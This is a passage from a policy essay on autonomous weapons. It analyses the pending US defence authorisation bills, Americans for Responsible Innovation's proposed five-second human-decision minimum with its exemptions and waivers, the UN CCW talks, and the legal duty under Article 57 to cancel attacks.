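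Congress could settle some of these questions in the annual defence authorisation bill, but it had not passed the fiscal 2027 bill by late November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate's version stalled when a vote to begin debate failed. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November, and talks were still under way on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Democratic majorities start again.

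According to NOTUS, the Senate version would bar the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But it does not specify what human judgment involves, so it would give the directive's vague standard the force of law without making it easier to measure. The incident reports could be more useful for studying timing if they had to record when the first sign of an error appeared, when someone ordered a stop and when the weapon responded.

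The Senate bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The House bill has no such provision. The command could time operators and overrides before units receive a weapon. It would also be under pressure to field weapons quickly, so its tests would need an independent check.

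Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, is not especially worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He told NOTUS that Congress could still make a difference by writing into law the central role of humans in decisions about force.

### The proposal for a five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress. Some defensive systems would be exempt.

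ARI draws on three kinds of evidence. From the first, the research on drivers discussed earlier, it concludes that people cannot build even minimal awareness in less than about three seconds and gain little after seven. However, in the main experiment it cites, people's errors about the speed of other cars were still shrinking at 20 seconds, and an object's speed matters a great deal when an operator has to distinguish an airliner from a missile.

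The second is research on telling friend from foe, which found that identification was much worse when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* treats ten seconds as the point after which waiting has real disadvantages. But the research concerns outdated data, and a person who spends 15 seconds studying a display that keeps updating does not have that problem.

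The third is the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says the operator had less than ten seconds, but the British board of inquiry contradicts that figure. Even if ARI's figure were right, it would be an odd argument for a five-second minimum, because a trained operator would have failed with nearly twice as long. ARI accepts that its minimum would not have solved this problem and says only that it "can make a fix possible".

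### What five seconds would change

The law's effect would depend on what happens when the five seconds end. ARI says its minimum would make semi-autonomous operation the default, which suggests that the weapon would wait for approval. But the proposal refers to a "decision window before autonomous lethal engagement", and a weapon that fires after five seconds unless someone objects could also satisfy that wording.

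If the weapon fires by default, five seconds is far too short for a difficult case. Under the assumptions used earlier for the airfield operator, about 1% of decisions would be complete within five seconds. If ten recommendations appeared at once, each with a five-second limit, one operator would have an average of half a second for each.

If the weapon waits for approval, the five-second minimum is less dangerous but also less useful, because a careful operator would usually need longer anyway. The rule would prevent instant approvals, but an operator could still spend the five seconds waiting for the button to unlock. ARI agrees that time is "a necessary but insufficient condition" and that operators also need training, displays that show the reasons for a recommendation, and superiors who expect them to question it.

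The proposal starts the clock when the machine makes its recommendation, so communication delay reduces the operator's time to decide. If a satellite link has a delay of one second each way, receiving the recommendation and returning the order take two seconds in total. That leaves three seconds to decide, which is ARI's own lower limit for minimal awareness.

A bill could avoid these problems by counting only time the operator can use, with the clock starting when the evidence appears on the operator's display and stopping when the operator gives the order. It could also require the weapon to wait for an answer and prevent the clocks for several recommendations from running at once.

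Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses that five seconds is a minimum, so commanders could require more time where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. Manufacturers might still design only to that minimum and, like Boeing, rely on an accepted figure instead of on how long people really take.

ARI's better argument, which does not depend on the exact number, is that the proposed law would shift the burden of justification from people who want to slow a weapon down to people who want to remove the human decision. Removing it would require a waiver or an exemption, and Congress would learn about each waiver.

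### The exemptions and faster enemies

The exemptions would cover active protection systems on vehicles, systems that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and other defences against incoming munitions. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that physics sets the time available in these cases and that the target is a projectile, not a person. This argument is convincing for a rocket that arrives in half a second.

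It is less convincing for longer-range air defence, because the exemption depends on the type of target, which the crew may misidentify. The table applies the proposal to the shootdowns described earlier, assuming it had covered them all.

| Case | What the crew or computer thought the target was | Would the exemption have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes | A fighter | No, but the captain had about 3 min 40 s |
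| Patriot and the Tornado | An anti-radiation missile | Probably |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | A ballistic missile | Probably |
| Flight 752 | A cruise missile | Probably |
| USS Gettysburg | Anti-ship missiles | Probably |

In four of the five cases, the misidentification that led to the attack would also have removed the five-second minimum. In the fifth, the captain already had far more than five seconds. A narrower exemption could rely on measurements instead of the system's classification, for example by covering only objects too small or too fast to be crewed aircraft. That would include a mortar shell but not a descending track at an airliner's speed.

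The waiver also needs limits. ARI compares it with existing rules for notifying Congress about covert action and cyber operations. But a commander who expected a long war might waive the minimum for every mission. Congress might then receive so many notices that nobody would read them. A waiver that expired after 30 days and applied to one type of weapon in one area would be easier to check.

The main military objection is that an enemy may not wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that if China or Russia fields systems that fire at machine speed, the minimum "will be a disadvantage". It replies that American forces already cope with slow links and computers, and that fast systems such as Aegis and Patriot still give supervisors a few seconds to intervene. Neither point fully answers the objection, because the minimum could add to existing delays, and a system that now gives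 supervisors two or three seconds would have to slow down unless exempt.

The effect of a delay depends on the engagement. A loitering munition can circle for five seconds with almost no disadvantage, but if a tank crew and an enemy machine spot each other at the same moment, five seconds may determine which of them survives. Often the operator can review the target while the weapon is still moving into range, so the review doesn't slow the engagement. ARI supports this view by quoting Paul Scharre, who thinks a person could authorise the targets in many missions without losing much time, because the person wouldn't also have to steer the weapon.

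ARI's second proposal has received less attention but may be more useful for timing. It would require an AI system to have a "model card" before the Pentagon awarded a contract. The card would list the system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. Congress could also require it to include the measured stop time and the test conditions. Each weapon would then have a limit based on evidence, whereas a single legal minimum would be the same for a munition and a warship.

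### The United Nations negotiations

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. Anews reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference did not authorize the group to negotiate a treaty.

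Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest.

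The largest military powers have been less willing to accept a treaty. Russia has argued for years that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and the United States has preferred non-binding commitments. Because the CCW works by consensus, either country can block a binding text. Shortly before the conference, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate through the Assembly, which votes by majority, as supporters of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons did. That would probably produce a stronger text, but the states with the most advanced weapons might not sign it.

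In their 2023 consensus report, the experts asked states to limit, when necessary, the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation, but they did not set a maximum duration. The Red Cross's call for timely deactivation goes further, because a weapon limited to one hour of operation can still be impossible to stop during that hour.

"Timely" intervention has to be defined relative to a deadline, which for a weapon in flight should be the point of no return. A treaty could not sensibly set the same time limit for every weapon, but it could require each state to set a maximum duration, measure how long a person needs to stop the weapon, and specify what the weapon does if its link fails. States might refuse to publish these figures because an enemy could use them, but they could still agree to carry out the tests and share the method.

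### Whether the duty to stop an attack requires the means to stop it

Humanitarian law already requires attackers to stop some attacks. Under Article 57 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with its military advantage. The United States is not a party to the Protocol. The Red Cross concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that the duty applies to every state, but in a softer form that requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack.

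On a narrow reading, this duty applies only while someone can still act, because the law does not require the impossible. Armies have always used shells and bullets that nobody can stop once fired. If the duty required every weapon to have an abort function, most existing ammunition would be illegal, and states have never interpreted it that way.

A broader reading starts from the objection that the narrow one would let a state avoid the duty by building weapons that nobody can stop, or by removing the video link so that a mistake never became apparent to anyone. Article 57 makes such choices harder to defend because it also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, in order to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Where civilians might appear and two munitions would do the job equally well, that rule favours one that can be called off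 over one that cannot.

The second reading is more persuasive for weapons that stay in the air for a long time, because people may arrive after the commander has approved the mission. How long the duty to cancel applies depends on when the attack legally begins. If it begins at launch, the duty covers the whole flight. If each dive is a separate attack, the duty may cover only the last few seconds, and the earlier part of the flight falls under the duty to verify targets.

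The duty to take precautions can also fall on different people at different times. Suppose a child runs into view after the loitering munition has passed its point of no return. The operator has not broken the duty to cancel, because cancelling is no longer possible. But the commander who allowed a long final dive beside a school may have failed earlier to take feasible precautions.

This gives lawyers a reason to examine stop times before a weapon enters service. It does not create a general duty to fit every weapon with an override, and "feasible" leaves room for military needs such as working under jamming. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A reviewer who learns that nobody can stop a munition during a one-hour search could make approval conditional on a shorter search, an area without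 roads or houses, or a working abort link.
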